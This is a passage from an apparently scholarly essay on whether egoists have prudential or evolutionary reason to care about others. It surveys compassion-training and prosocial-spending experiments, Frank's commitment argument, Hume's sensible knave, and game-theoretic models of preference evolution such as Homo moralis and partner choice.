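Nobody can simply decide to have a new desire, but Parfit lists indirect ways to acquire one. People can develop habits, come to enjoy things they at first disliked, change jobs, move house, read certain books or have children, all with fairly predictable effects on what they care about. Hooker adds that young people who choose a school or career often know that they are also choosing their later desires. He warns that the effort may outweigh the benefit of changing, and that some people may be unable to develop benevolence at all.

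Most people already care somewhat about others. The encyclopedia describes what Kavka called predominant egoism, the view that people rarely act unselfishly, and do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when the beneficiaries are family, friends or favourite causes. If that is right, an ordinary person's coefficient of sympathy is above zero toward nearly everyone but high only toward a few people close to them. Hooker expects the same pattern when people deliberately try to care more. He thinks most of us could fairly easily come to care more about neighbours and colleagues, but would find it hard to care about people with whom we share little beyond being human.

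Psychologists have tested part of this by training people in compassion. In 2013 Helen Weng, Richard Davidson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported a trial that randomly assigned 41 adults to one of two kinds of training, which they practised for half an hour a day for two weeks. One group practised wishing that loved ones, themselves, strangers and people they found difficult would be relieved of suffering. The other practised reinterpreting upsetting events to make them less upsetting. Everyone then watched an anonymous player treat another unfairly in a money game, and could spend their own money to make the unfair player give the victim twice that amount. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average and the other group $0.62.

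The victims were strangers who could not return the favour, so this looks like more than good manners. But the training lasted only two weeks, the groups were small, and the researchers measured the spending immediately afterwards. The game also can't separate sympathy for the victim from anger at the cheat, since either could lead someone to spend the same amount.

The ReSource project, which the neuroscientist Tania Singer led in Germany, was much larger. About 330 adults took part, including a comparison group of some 90 who received no training. The others practised daily for up to nine months, in three-month blocks. One block trained attention, another compassion and gratitude, and another the ability to take other people's perspectives. Anne Böckler, Singer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the compassion block increased what they called altruistically motivated behaviour, which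 they measured with tasks such as sharing money and giving to charity. Attention training alone did not increase this behaviour, and the compassion block did not increase behaviour that follows social norms, such as punishing people who are unfair.

That contrast is the best evidence here that training can change motives, since people who had merely learned to behave properly should also have become stricter about the norms. But it doesn't rule out the kind of egoistic explanation that Batson tested in his experiments on empathy. People who have just spent three months on compassion know what their teachers hope to see, and may feel bad about disappointing them. People who volunteer for months of meditation are also probably not very egoistic to begin with.

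A review by Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil, also from 2018, is more discouraging. They pooled randomised trials of meditation and found that it improved compassion and empathy, but not aggression, prejudice or feeling connected to others. Compassion rose only in trials that compared the meditators with people on a waiting list rather than people doing another activity, and only where one of the study's authors had taught the course. Weng's trial is stronger in that it had an active comparison group, but the general pattern suggests that enthusiasm and expectation account for part of the effect.

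All these experiments use small stakes. A person who gives up an extra fifty cents for a stranger has moved a little way from pure egoism, and half an hour of training a day is a small effort for that change. Bloggs would have to give up months of comfort, and the soldier his life, and no trial of compassion training has tested sacrifices like these.

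## Does caring about others pay?

Suppose that Bloggs, an egoist, could learn to care about other people as much as he chose. Edgeworth claimed that an egoist would also have a motive to do so, which means that caring more would have to make Bloggs happier. He might enjoy helping people, other people might treat him better, and he might benefit from keeping up with his society's rising moral standards.

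### The pleasure of helping

In 2008 the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 Canadian students five or twenty dollars each. They randomly assigned some to spend the money on themselves that day and the rest to spend it on someone else. By telephone that evening, the students who had spent it on others reported being happier. Random assignment made this better evidence than a survey, where givers may be happier only because happy or wealthy people give more. But the sample was very small. Aknin, Whillans and colleagues (2019), in *Happiness and Prosocial Behavior*, warned that groups of fewer than 50 people are barely large enough to show that men weigh more than women.

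Aknin and others therefore ran larger experiments and preregistered them, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data. *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020) reports three. In the first, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier immediately afterwards. In the second, 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else, and those who recalled spending on someone else were no happier. The researchers suspected that people had not been attentive enough, so they made the task more engaging and repeated it with 5,199 people. This time, recalling generous spending made people slightly happier. Another replication, *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, repeated the 2008 experiment with 133 people. It found no significant difference in happiness between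 the two groups when it used the original analysis, but it did find one when it used a more direct measure of happiness.

Acts of kindness have a small average effect on the helper's wellbeing. In 2018, Curry, Rowland and colleagues pooled 27 experiments and found that kindness raised it by 0.28 of a standard deviation. At that size, someone who has just done something kind will be happier than someone who hasn't about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if kindness made no difference. A large survey, *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, found a slightly weaker link, 0.21, between spending on others and happiness.

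*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* reviews all 15 preregistered experiments on spending money on others that had been published by then. It concludes that the results look mixed but that the emotional benefit holds up in large samples. Two of the reviewers, Dunn and Aknin, had made this claim famous, but a later review also supports it. *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments* reports that 19 of the 71 experiments on helping and happiness were preregistered, and only about half of those 19 were large enough. The large studies of spending on others showed gains most consistently.

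Some of these studies tested people who might seem unlikely to enjoy helping. *Does Helping Promote Well-Being in At-Risk Youth and Ex-Offender Samples?* reports that people with criminal records felt better after buying something for a needy child than for themselves. A preregistered replication with 1,295 people with criminal records found the same once the researchers controlled for initial happiness. Aknin and colleagues also describe a three-week experiment in which 348 people either helped others in their daily lives or did not. The least agreeable participants gained the most life satisfaction from helping. This is encouraging for Edgeworth, because egoists are probably not very agreeable either.

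The evidence that volunteering makes people happier is weaker than the evidence for small gifts. Surveys in over 130 countries show that volunteers are happier than other people, but experiments often find no effect. Whillans, Seider and colleagues (2016), in *Does volunteering improve well-being?*, studied a programme at a Catholic university in the United States that had more applicants than places and selected students at random. The 232 students who got a place volunteered for nearly 11 hours a week in homeless shelters, schools and similar settings, while the 56 on the waiting list volunteered for about four. At the end the two groups were equally happy. The data were about eleven times more likely if volunteering had no effect than if it had a moderate one. The researchers did not try to rule out a small effect, and the students also had to take a philosophy course, which may have cancelled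 out some of the benefit.

Two other studies had better results. Jiang, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults*, randomly assigned 375 people in Hong Kong, aged 50 to 70, to telephone isolated older people for two hours a week or to attend classes. After six months the callers were less lonely and more satisfied with their lives. After a year only those who had kept volunteering for more than two hours a week were still better off, though those who enjoyed it may have been the most likely to continue. According to *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults*, a companion paper on the people who received the calls, all the volunteers had felt lonely at the start, so they had more to gain than the students.

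The other study, *Happy to help*, covered more than 9,000 volunteers in a national programme in England during the Covid-19 pandemic. The programme had more volunteers than tasks and handed out the tasks at random. Volunteers who got tasks were more satisfied with their lives than those who did not. Some of the difference may come from the disappointment of people who signed up to help in an emergency and then heard nothing.

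### Which kinds of caring feel good

An egoist persuaded by these results would still want to know whom to care about. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing*, a 2025 review with new survey data, concludes that helping brings the most happiness when the helper feels connected to the recipient, chooses freely to help and can see that the help made a difference. Spending on close friends and family makes people happier than spending on acquaintances. In one experiment, students could give some or all of ten dollars to a charity. Those who gave more were happier if the charity explained that ten dollars buys a bed net to protect a child from malaria, but not if it didn't explain what the money would do.

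Hooker had predicted this pattern in his thesis. We take pleasure in someone's good fortune only when we know about it, and we most often know about the fortunes of people we see regularly. He concluded that it is prudent to be benevolent towards some people, but probably not towards everyone.

An impartial person wants to help where the need is greatest, whether or not he can see the result. In 1993, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the satisfaction of giving depends as little on the number helped, an egoist can get nearly all of it by saving the 2,000 and keeping the rest of his money. The World Happiness Report also notes that activism, unlike other ways of helping, is not associated with wellbeing,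 and suggests that activists seldom see the effects of their work.

Motives may matter too. In several studies, volunteers who wanted to help others were happier than those who wanted something for themselves. If their motives caused the difference, an egoist who does good deeds to cheer himself up will be disappointed, and will do better to acquire a real concern for other people. That would support Edgeworth's view that the egoist should change his motives as well as his conduct. But most of these studies only compared people who already had different motives, and in the trial by Whillans and colleagues the students' motives made no difference.

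None of the experiments tested a large sacrifice. Someone who feels better after spending a stranger's five dollars on a friend has given up nothing of his own. Kidney donors give up far more, and they tend to be most positive about their decision if they feel that the kidney helped the recipient survive. But doctors screen donors carefully, and people who offer a kidney already care a great deal about others, so we cannot infer that an egoist would be glad to have donated.

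### Why real concern might attract better partners

Most people want affection, and few will keep feeling it for someone who does not care about them. Hooker thinks this is the best prudential argument for benevolence, and that it gives each of us a reason to care about the people whose concern we need. People differ in how many friends they need. Business partners don't have to be friends, since each can stop cooperating if the other stops.

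That works only if each partner can see what the other is doing. The American economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), described two people who could open a restaurant together. One is a talented cook and the other a good manager. The cook could take secret payments from suppliers and the manager could alter the accounts, and neither could catch the other. If both are egoists, each expects the other to cheat, and they may never open the restaurant. If both would feel terrible about cheating a partner, both can prosper. Frank argued that people benefit from such feelings provided that others can detect them. He thought they could, because feelings show in our faces, voices and posture in ways that are hard to fake.

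The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises much the same objection that Parfit raised against Gauthier, that an egoist need only seem to care. This is often true, but less so in Frank's restaurant, where an honest cook and a cunning one both have spotless records because no one has ever caught the cunning one. The manager has to judge the cook's character, and the objection's strength depends on how well he can do that.

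Suppose people meet in pairs and each can help the other, giving up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. Some people are helpers, who help anyone they judge to be a helper. The rest are egoists, who never help. Each judgement is right with probability *r*, and *p* is the share of helpers in the population.

When a helper meets another helper, he receives 3 if the other recognises him and pays 1 if he recognises the other, so the meeting is worth 2*r* to him on average. When he meets an egoist, he pays 1 if he is fooled, which happens with probability 1 − *r*. His average result is therefore 2*pr* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An egoist gains only when he fools a helper, and his average result is 3*p*(1 − *r*). The helper does better if

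*p* > (1 − *r*) / 2(2*r* − 1)

At *r* = 0.8 the right-hand side is 1/6, so caring is advantageous once helpers make up more than a sixth of the population. At *r* = 0.6 the right-hand side is 1, so caring is never advantageous.

| Share of helpers | Helper, *r* = 0.8 | Egoist, *r* = 0.8 | Helper, *r* = 0.6 | Egoist, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.37 | 0.02 |
| 10% | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
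| 1/6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

Psychologists have measured something close to *r*. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies of lie detection in 2006 and found that people could tell lies from truths only 54 per cent of the time, which is too low for caring to serve self-interest in this example. But the judges in those studies mostly watched strangers briefly. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let people talk for half an hour before a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The players could then predict one another's choices better than chance. Colleagues who have worked together for ten years should do better. So Frank's argument is much stronger for friends, spouses and business partners than for people we meet once.

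There may also be more helpers than an egoist expects. The World Happiness Report compares how many people think a stranger would return a lost wallet with how many wallets are returned when researchers lose them on purpose. In Toronto, people expected strangers to return 23 per cent of the wallets, but strangers returned over 80 per cent. In a study of 40 countries, people returned 51 per cent of the wallets that contained money and 40 per cent of those that did not. An egoist who refuses to care about others because he believes nearly everyone is like him may be overestimating how many egoists there are.

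The helpers in this example are not impartial, though. Each act of help takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, so a utilitarian would want to help everyone, including the egoists. He would then lose 1 at every meeting and do worse than the selective helpers. With *r* at 0.8 and helpers at half the population, he would average 0.20, less than the 0.30 that an egoist gets. He would overtake the egoist only if selective helpers made up more than five ninths of the population.

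Some good deeds also improve a person's reputation in much more rewarding ways than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would gain more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief. The people at the opera may become his friends and customers, while the people in the famine will never meet him.

### Being ahead of one's time

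Like the first honest person among Gauthier's cheats, the first helper in a population of egoists can only lose. If he can find others like him, he may do well by living and trading among them, because his success depends on the share of helpers among the people he meets. But the more he keeps to such a group, the less he resembles a utilitarian, who gives everyone's interests equal weight.

Edgeworth might answer that the egoist should look further ahead. Suppose a man of 25 becomes the first helper, he meets the same number of people every year, and the share of helpers then rises by one percentage point a year. With *r* at 0.8, he does worse than an egoist until he is nearly 42. After that he does better, and by 58 he has made up his losses. If he expects a long life, changing is in his interest. But if the share rises by only half a point a year, he will not break even until he is 91.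 Even in the faster case, a man who waits until 41 to change does better than the man who changed at 25, since he gets all the later gains and none of the earlier losses.

So if standards are rising, an egoist should usually aim to keep pace with them, not get ahead. He has reason to start a little early, because he may need several years to become the person others will soon expect, and he cannot know exactly when opinion will turn. But neither reason justifies going far beyond the standards of his day, as an impartial person would often have to do.

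People also reward and punish one another according to the morality they currently accept, whether or not it is a good one. Hooker thinks that most of us gain from wanting to obey our society's rules, because we have to obey them anyway and it is more pleasant to do so willingly. Someone whose moral feelings are ahead of his time loses this advantage. He feels bound to do things that nobody will reward, and he may feel guilty about things that everybody expects of him. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, an American who sheltered someone escaping from slavery risked six months in prison and a fine of $1,000.

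Early opponents of slavery show how differently such people could fare. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who lived near Philadelphia, protested so fiercely against slave-owning that the Quakers expelled him in 1738. Twenty years later, shortly before he died, the Quakers decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. In 1837 a mob in Alton, Illinois, killed Elijah Lovejoy, a 34-year-old newspaper editor who was defending his printing press. Another mob dragged the editor William Lloyd Garrison through Boston with a rope in 1835, but he lived to see slavery abolished, and in the 1860s his admirers raised about $30,000 for him. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the British Parliament, was famous for most of his life and is buried in Westminster Abbey.

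Some people have lost customers or positions by acting on their principles and later regained them. George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, recalled in his journal that many of the first Quaker tradesmen lost their customers because people disliked their odd manners. Once people found that Quakers kept their word and did not overcharge, they went looking for Quaker shops. Sidgwick resigned his fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1869 because he no longer believed the religious doctrines that fellows had to accept. Parliament abolished the requirement two years later, and Trinity elected him to a fellowship again in 1885.

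An egoist cannot work out his own chances of being rewarded from these cases. We remember people whose causes succeeded, and we have mostly forgotten those who suffered for causes that failed or that took two centuries to win. Honour goes mainly to leaders, while thousands of people who signed petitions or refused to buy slave-grown sugar got nothing for it. Garrison and Sidgwick did not act for a reward, and an egoist counting on one might well have given up before it came.

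One could reply that righting a great wrong is an achievement, and that achievements make a life better even if they bring no honour or pleasure, but Hooker doubts this. He compares a man who achieved nothing but had deep and lasting friendships with a man who spent his whole adult life righting a great wrong and had no friends, pleasure or comfort. We may admire the second man more, but we also feel sorrier for him, and Hooker thinks we would not feel any sorrier if he had been less moral. If Hooker is right, the man's moral success did not make his life any better for him.

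### The sensible knave

David Hume described the most difficult kind of egoist, the "sensible knave", in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy. He keeps his promises, pays his debts and has a good name. But he thinks the wisest person is one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions", so he cheats whenever there is no real risk of discovery.

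Hume's first answer was that honest people have peace of mind and an awareness of their own integrity, which a knave gives up for trinkets. This is a good reason for an honest person to stay honest. Hooker compares two taxpayers, one of whom would feel so guilty about cheating that the money would not be worth it, while the other would feel nothing and so would gain by cheating. Hume admitted that if a man's heart does not rebel against cheating, it will be hard to find an argument that satisfies him.

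Hume's other answer was that knaves tend to overreach. They mean to cheat "with moderation and secrecy", but then they give in to a tempting opportunity and are caught. On this view, a settled honest character is safer than a policy of making exceptions, because people who look for exceptions will find too many. Hooker's explanation is that the profit from cheating usually comes soon and the punishment later, and people who care too much about the near future tend to overestimate the profit and underestimate the risk. A cheat must also take care never to give himself away, which is tiring.

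Suppose a knave gains 1 unit from a secret fraud and loses 200 if he is found out. On safe occasions the chance of discovery is one in 1,000, so the expected loss is 0.2 and he gains on average. On risky occasions the chance is one in 20, so the expected loss is 10. If he can always tell the two apart, he can profit on average by cheating only on safe occasions. But if more than about one in twelve of the occasions he thinks are safe are really risky, he will lose on average and would be better off never cheating.

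This answer works for most people facing most small, everyday temptations, because few of us judge such risks well and the gains are not worth much thought. It is much weaker when the gain is large. If the fraud would bring in 50 units instead of 1, the knave can misjudge many occasions and still come out ahead, and he can take weeks to check whether this one is safe. Hooker's example is a bank clerk who has reliable figures on how often clerks get away with embezzling money. Some people also judge risks better than others, and a careful knave may decide to get better at calculating them instead of becoming honest.

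Hooker rejects the argument that uncertainty about the risks makes it prudent to avoid the act with the worst possible outcome, and therefore never to cheat. He answers that we usually have some idea of the chances, and it would be foolish to ignore it. Avoiding the worst possible outcome regardless of its probability would also stop us from ever crossing a road.

He concludes that most people would be better off wanting to keep their society's moral rules for the rules' own sake, but not so strongly that this desire always overrides their others. A stronger desire would bring a little more pleasure in doing right, but he thinks that for most of us this would not make up for the extra sacrifices. So the argument from character can give the egoist reason to become a decent neighbour, but one who would still steal if the prize were large enough and the risk small enough.

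### Giving up one's life, and helping people not yet born

The argument from character gives a person little reason to die for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cooperation brings a long-term gain in return for a short-term loss, and a person who gives up his life will not be alive to receive that gain. He will not enjoy having been brave, and nobody can treat him better afterwards.

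Frank's argument may still apply before the danger comes, however. Suppose that a regiment whose soldiers all stand by one another loses 5 per cent of its men, while a regiment whose soldiers run when they can loses 20 per cent. If the officers of the first regiment can tell who would run and turn those men away, a recruit who would stay at his post has a better chance of surviving the war than one who would not. It is then in his interest to be the sort of person who would die for his comrades. Like the young man who cultivated sympathy for the sake of friendship, he may still end up at a post where it would be better for him to run. The argument also depends on a group that can choose its members and protect them, so it gives the recruit no reason to be willing to die for strangers in another country, who could do neither.

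People not yet born can do even less for him. They cannot befriend him, trade with him or punish him, and he will never see what his help did for them. A knave can cheat them safely, because they cannot find him out until he is dead. If he uses up the soil of a farm he will never sell, fear of being caught gives him no reason to stop.

The obvious reply is that most people care about their children and grandchildren. A man who does will want to leave them a good farm and a peaceful country, which also benefit people outside his family. A descendant ten generations from now may have as many as 1,024 ancestors who are alive today, so he shares an interest in that descendant with many strangers. But if he gives his children half the weight he gives himself, and halves the weight again with each generation, that descendant counts for less than a thousandth of what he does. A man without children,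 or without much feeling for them, has no such reason to help others.

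## Does evolution favour impartial concern?

Caring more about others might not make Bloggs any happier, yet concern for others could still spread. Natural selection favours inherited traits that lead to more surviving descendants, whether or not they make anyone happy. People also pick up values from parents, teachers and successful neighbours without working out what they stand to gain. Edgeworth expected the coefficient of sympathy, λ, to rise towards 1 over the generations. He relied partly on the inheritance of acquired sympathy, which biology has since ruled out, so the rise would have to come from natural selection or culture.

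### Altruism with and without motives

Biologists call an act altruistic if it reduces the actor's expected number of offspring and increases someone else's. The definition does not depend on the actor's motives. A worker bee that dies after stinging a bear is an altruist in this sense, though few people think she cares about the hive. A father who loves his children and works himself ill to feed them is not an altruist in this sense if his work gives him more surviving offspring. A childless aunt who pays for her nephews' food only because she dreads her sister's reproaches might be both a biological altruist and a complete egoist.

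Critics of evolutionary models of morality complain that the models don't specify what they are supposed to explain. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, answers with a definition that the models can represent, on which morality is a matter of emotion. That helps, but the aunt's dread is an emotion too, so a model of moral emotions could still be a model of egoists.

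Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson gave a reason to expect some real concern, at least for one's children. A parent who wants only to avoid feeling bad will help a crying child only if the crying makes him feel bad. A parent who also wants the child to be well has a second motive that still works when the first one fails. If the second motive takes few extra resources to develop, selection should favour having both. But this argument applies where helping already increases the number of the helper's surviving offspring, so it does not by itself explain concern for a stranger's child.

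### Relatives, partners and tribes

In 1964 the English biologist William Hamilton explained how selection can favour sacrifices for relatives. A gene that leads its bearer to help a brother may be helping another copy of itself. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours the helpful act if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. This is roughly the chance that a gene in one of them is also present in the other because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

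Hamilton's rule has the same form as Edgeworth's comparison, with relatedness, *r*, in place of λ. Bloggs needed a coefficient above one third to hand over the medicine. If his loss and Jones's gain were measured in offspring, selection would favour giving the medicine to a full brother but not to a half-brother or a cousin. Relatedness reaches 1 only between identical twins, and for a stranger it is close to zero.

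Reciprocity can extend help beyond relatives. The American biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper if the other person is likely to return the favour. If each favour sets the helper back 1 unit and gives the recipient 3, two people who help each other whenever they meet will both do better than if either stopped, provided that the chance of another meeting is always more than one third. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) distinguish this direct reciprocity from indirect reciprocity, in which I help you because I have seen you treat others well, and generalized reciprocity, in which I help you because other people have treated me well.

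Generalized reciprocity can extend kindness to a complete stranger, but the kindness has to keep circulating among people who can pass it on. Hens and people who will be born in 2300 cannot take part in this exchange, yet Sidgwick's utilitarian must count the interests of both.

People help strangers whom they will never meet again. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review experiments in which one anonymous player receives some money and may share it with another who cannot reciprocate. Many give something, most often half. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used simulations to show that selection for reciprocity can produce this generosity as a by-product, because people can't be sure whether they will meet again. Suppose that doing a favour leaves the helper 1 unit worse off, that refusing it ends the relationship, and that a lasting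 relationship would leave the helper 20 units better off overall. Helping is then better on average if the chance of a lasting relationship is more than 1 in 21, so even someone who is 90 per cent sure of never seeing a stranger again should help.

This explains generosity towards people who look as if they might matter later, and that generosity might extend to some who won't, but it doesn't produce a fixed concern for the stranger's welfare. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist John List in which about 70 per cent of players gave something to a person who had less. When List also allowed players to take a dollar from that person, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. If the players had been weighing the other person's money against their own, an option that most of them didn't want should have made no difference.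 They seem to have given at least partly to avoid making the meanest choice the rules allowed.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin offered a third route, arguing that a tribe with many brave, loyal and sympathetic members, always ready to help one another, would defeat most other tribes, and that this would be natural selection. He also saw the difficulty that, within any tribe, the bravest men risk their lives most and on average leave fewer children than the others.

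A small calculation shows how both points can be true. Suppose two tribes have 100 people each, with 80 public-spirited members in the first and 20 in the second. Without any public spirit, everyone would have 2 children. Each public-spirited person has 0.2 fewer children, but his work adds one child to the tribe, spread evenly over its members. In the first tribe, selfish people then have 2.8 children each and public-spirited people 2.6. In the second they have 2.2 and 2.0. Public-spirited people have fewer children than their selfish neighbours, so their share of each tribe falls. But the first tribe grows faster, so their share of the two tribes together rises from 50 per cent to 51.7.

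If the tribes start with 60 and 40 public-spirited members, the overall share falls to 48.3 per cent. The outcome depends on whom each kind of person lives with. In the first case, on average 68 per cent of a public-spirited person's fellow tribesmen are public-spirited, compared with 32 per cent of a selfish person's. Game theorists call the gap between these figures *assortativity* and write it σ (sigma). It is 0.36 in the first case and only 0.04 in the second. Public spirit spreads if σ times the benefit is greater than the cost, which is Hamilton's rule with σ in place of relatedness.

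Darwin's argument therefore works only if tribes keep differing from one another, even though selection within each tribe reduces those differences. It also favours concern only for one's own tribe, because a soldier who cared as much for the enemy as for his own side would not help his tribe win the wars that are supposed to spread sympathy.

### Letting preferences evolve

In the models so far, selection acts directly on behaviour, but Edgeworth's claim was about what people want. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, which models how preferences evolve. People act on their preferences, and their actions bring them material payoffs, such as food, money or children. The preferences of people with higher payoffs then become more common through inheritance or imitation. A preference for something other than material success can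 therefore spread if people who have it get higher payoffs.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, used this approach to ask which preferences would survive. They imagined people meeting in pairs, where *x* is what I do, *y* is what you do, and π(*x*, *y*) is my material payoff. They allowed any preferences at all, and the ones that proved stable had the form

*u* = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

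The first term is my payoff given what you actually do. The second is the payoff I would get if you acted as I do, so it measures how good my action would be as a rule for everyone. Alger and Weibull compare this to Kant's principle. The number κ (kappa) is a person's degree of morality. A person with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with κ = 1 always does what would be best if everyone did it.

Suppose two neighbours maintain a ditch that drains both their fields. If one puts in *x* units of work and the other puts in *y*, the first gets a payoff of *x* + *y* − *x*²/2, since both benefit from all the work and each bears the cost of his own. A selfish person increases *x* until one more unit of work costs him as much as it brings him, at *x* = 1. Their combined payoff is greatest when each contributes 2. A person with morality κ maximises (1 + κ)*x* − *x*²/2, plus a term he can't affect,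 so he contributes 1 + κ.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that selection leads to κ = σ. To see why, suppose that everyone in the ditch example contributes the same amount, and a few newcomers arrive whose different preferences lead each of them to contribute *y*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and otherwise meets one of the original people. His average payoff is therefore (1 + σ)*y* − *y*²/2, plus a term that doesn't depend on *y*. This is highest when *y* = 1 + σ, however much the original people contribute.

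| What everyone else contributes | What each of them gets | Best a newcomer can get, σ = 0 | Best a newcomer can get, σ = 0.5 | Best a newcomer can get, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.88 | 2 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.13 | 2 |

If people meet at random, σ is 0. Selfish newcomers then do better than any population that contributes more than 1, and only a population that contributes 1 is stable. At σ = 0.5, newcomers who contribute 1.5 can displace both egoists and people who contribute 2. Full contribution is stable only at σ = 1, where people meet only their own kind.

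The same result holds for Edgeworth's λ. Someone who maximises his own payoff plus λ times his neighbour's payoff contributes 1 + λ, so in this example selection pushes λ towards σ, whether it starts above or below σ.

### How high assortativity can go

Alger and Weibull calculate σ for some real cases. Suppose a rare value passes from parents to children, and each child takes after one parent or the other with equal chance. A child with the value almost certainly has only one parent with it, so a brother or sister has it with probability one half. σ is therefore 1/2 among siblings, whether the value passes through genes or upbringing.

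Among unrelated people, σ comes from the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who often go into partnership with a classmate after graduating. If a new ethics course changes the views of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, then σ is about 0.2. Selection would then favour a slightly moral business world, in which people give a weight of 0.2 to doing what would be best if everyone did it.

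That may be too little to change how people behave. In one example, two people each choose whether to cheat. Both get 5 if neither cheats and 3 if both do. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 7 and the other gets 2. Alger and Weibull show that a person with κ below 1/4 always cheats, as an egoist would, while someone with κ above 2/3 never does.

In the model, the same person may also be fairly moral at home, where σ is high, and selfish in the market, where it is low. If people can recognise one another's groups but not one another's values, selection favours no morality towards other groups. The business graduates would give a weight of about 0.4 to doing right by their classmates and none to doing right by anyone else. This is Kavka's group egoism again, produced by selection instead of calculation.

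The result depends on restrictive assumptions. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences or choose partners on that basis, and each person is equally likely to be in either position. Alger and Weibull apply this last assumption to a rich person and a poor one, either of whom could have been the rich one. If happiness is the logarithm of wealth, a rich person with morality κ gives until the poor one has κ times as much as he has. With 90 units against 10 and κ at 0.5, he gives away about 23. With κ at 0.1, he gives nothing. But a slave-owner will never turn out to be one of his own slaves, and nobody alive today will turn out to have been born in 2300. The argument gives no reason to think that selection favours concern for people whose positions one could not have occupied.

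Even a κ of 1 would not make someone a utilitarian. Suppose a boat moves only if one person rows and the other steers, which gives the rower 1 and the steerer 2, and that everyone in some country always steers. A utilitarian visitor will row, because that makes the total 3 instead of 0, and so will an egoist, who prefers 1 to nothing. A visitor with κ = 1 does what would be best if both people did the same, which is to toss a coin between rowing and steering, so half the time the boat doesn't move. Alger and Weibull, who give this example as a table of payoffs, conclude that the natives would rather meet the egoist.

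The *Homo moralis* result may need revising even within its own framework. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem and a way to repair it. It also shows that the theorem fails if people can randomise between actions in equilibrium. In that case, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which Edgeworth's λ describes. This supports Edgeworth's formula, but the degree of concern still depends on assortativity.

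### Seeing preferences and choosing partners

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, by Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu (2026), gives the fullest account of what changes when preferences are visible. It starts from an earlier result by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, in whose model people meet at random. Selfish behaviour survives in that model if people can't see one another's preferences. If they can, only behaviour that gives the highest payoff to the pair survives, because newcomers who recognise one another can cooperate among themselves without giving anything away to the rest.

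Wang and Wu also let people choose their partners. In one of their examples, a pair does best when one person takes a hard job, worth 2 to him, and the other takes an easy job, worth 8. Two egoists both insist on the easy job and get 3 each, because whoever should do the hard job always does better by refusing. Two people who take turns get 5 each on average, so the egoists' share of the population falls.

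A pure utilitarian is also vulnerable, because he cares only that the total is 10, not who gets the 8. A partner who does care can leave him with the hard job permanently. Wang and Wu show that utilitarian preferences are safe only in games where every outcome with the highest total gives both people the same payoff. Sidgwick's case of the soldier is not such a game.

They also show that no mixture with a fixed weight between 0 and 1 is safe in every game. For any such λ, there is some game in which people with other preferences do better. Two more complicated kinds of preference succeed when everyone can see them:

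- Some people insist first on the highest total and then, within that limit, want as much as possible for themselves. If one of them gets less than half, he leaves and finds another like himself to take turns with.
- Some people care only about dealings with their own kind, and within those dealings want the highest total. They may accept the hard job for ever, but the gain goes to someone who shares their preferences.

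When preferences are hidden, only the second kind always succeeds. Someone of the first kind who is stuck with the hard job may be afraid to leave, because the next partner could be an impostor who treats him worse. Someone of the second kind cares only about his own kind, so he gives no weight to his dealings with outsiders and risks nothing he values by leaving. The preferences that do best when people can choose partners freely are therefore generous to insiders and indifferent to everyone else.

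That conclusion depends on how easily people can leave. In the model, anyone dissatisfied can freely switch to a better partner, but real people who gave up profitable dealings with outsiders would often be worse off. Wang and Wu also construct a population of two kinds that each care about the other kind rather than their own. It is stable too, so favouring one's own is not the only possibility, though neither kind cares about everyone.

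Choosing one's partners can matter even more when some people give up the ability to cheat. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who would like to cooperate and can delegate their decisions to an AI system that cannot cheat. Egoists see this and cheat them, so cooperative people become rarer over time. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose system can cheat, one possible outcome avoids this decline.

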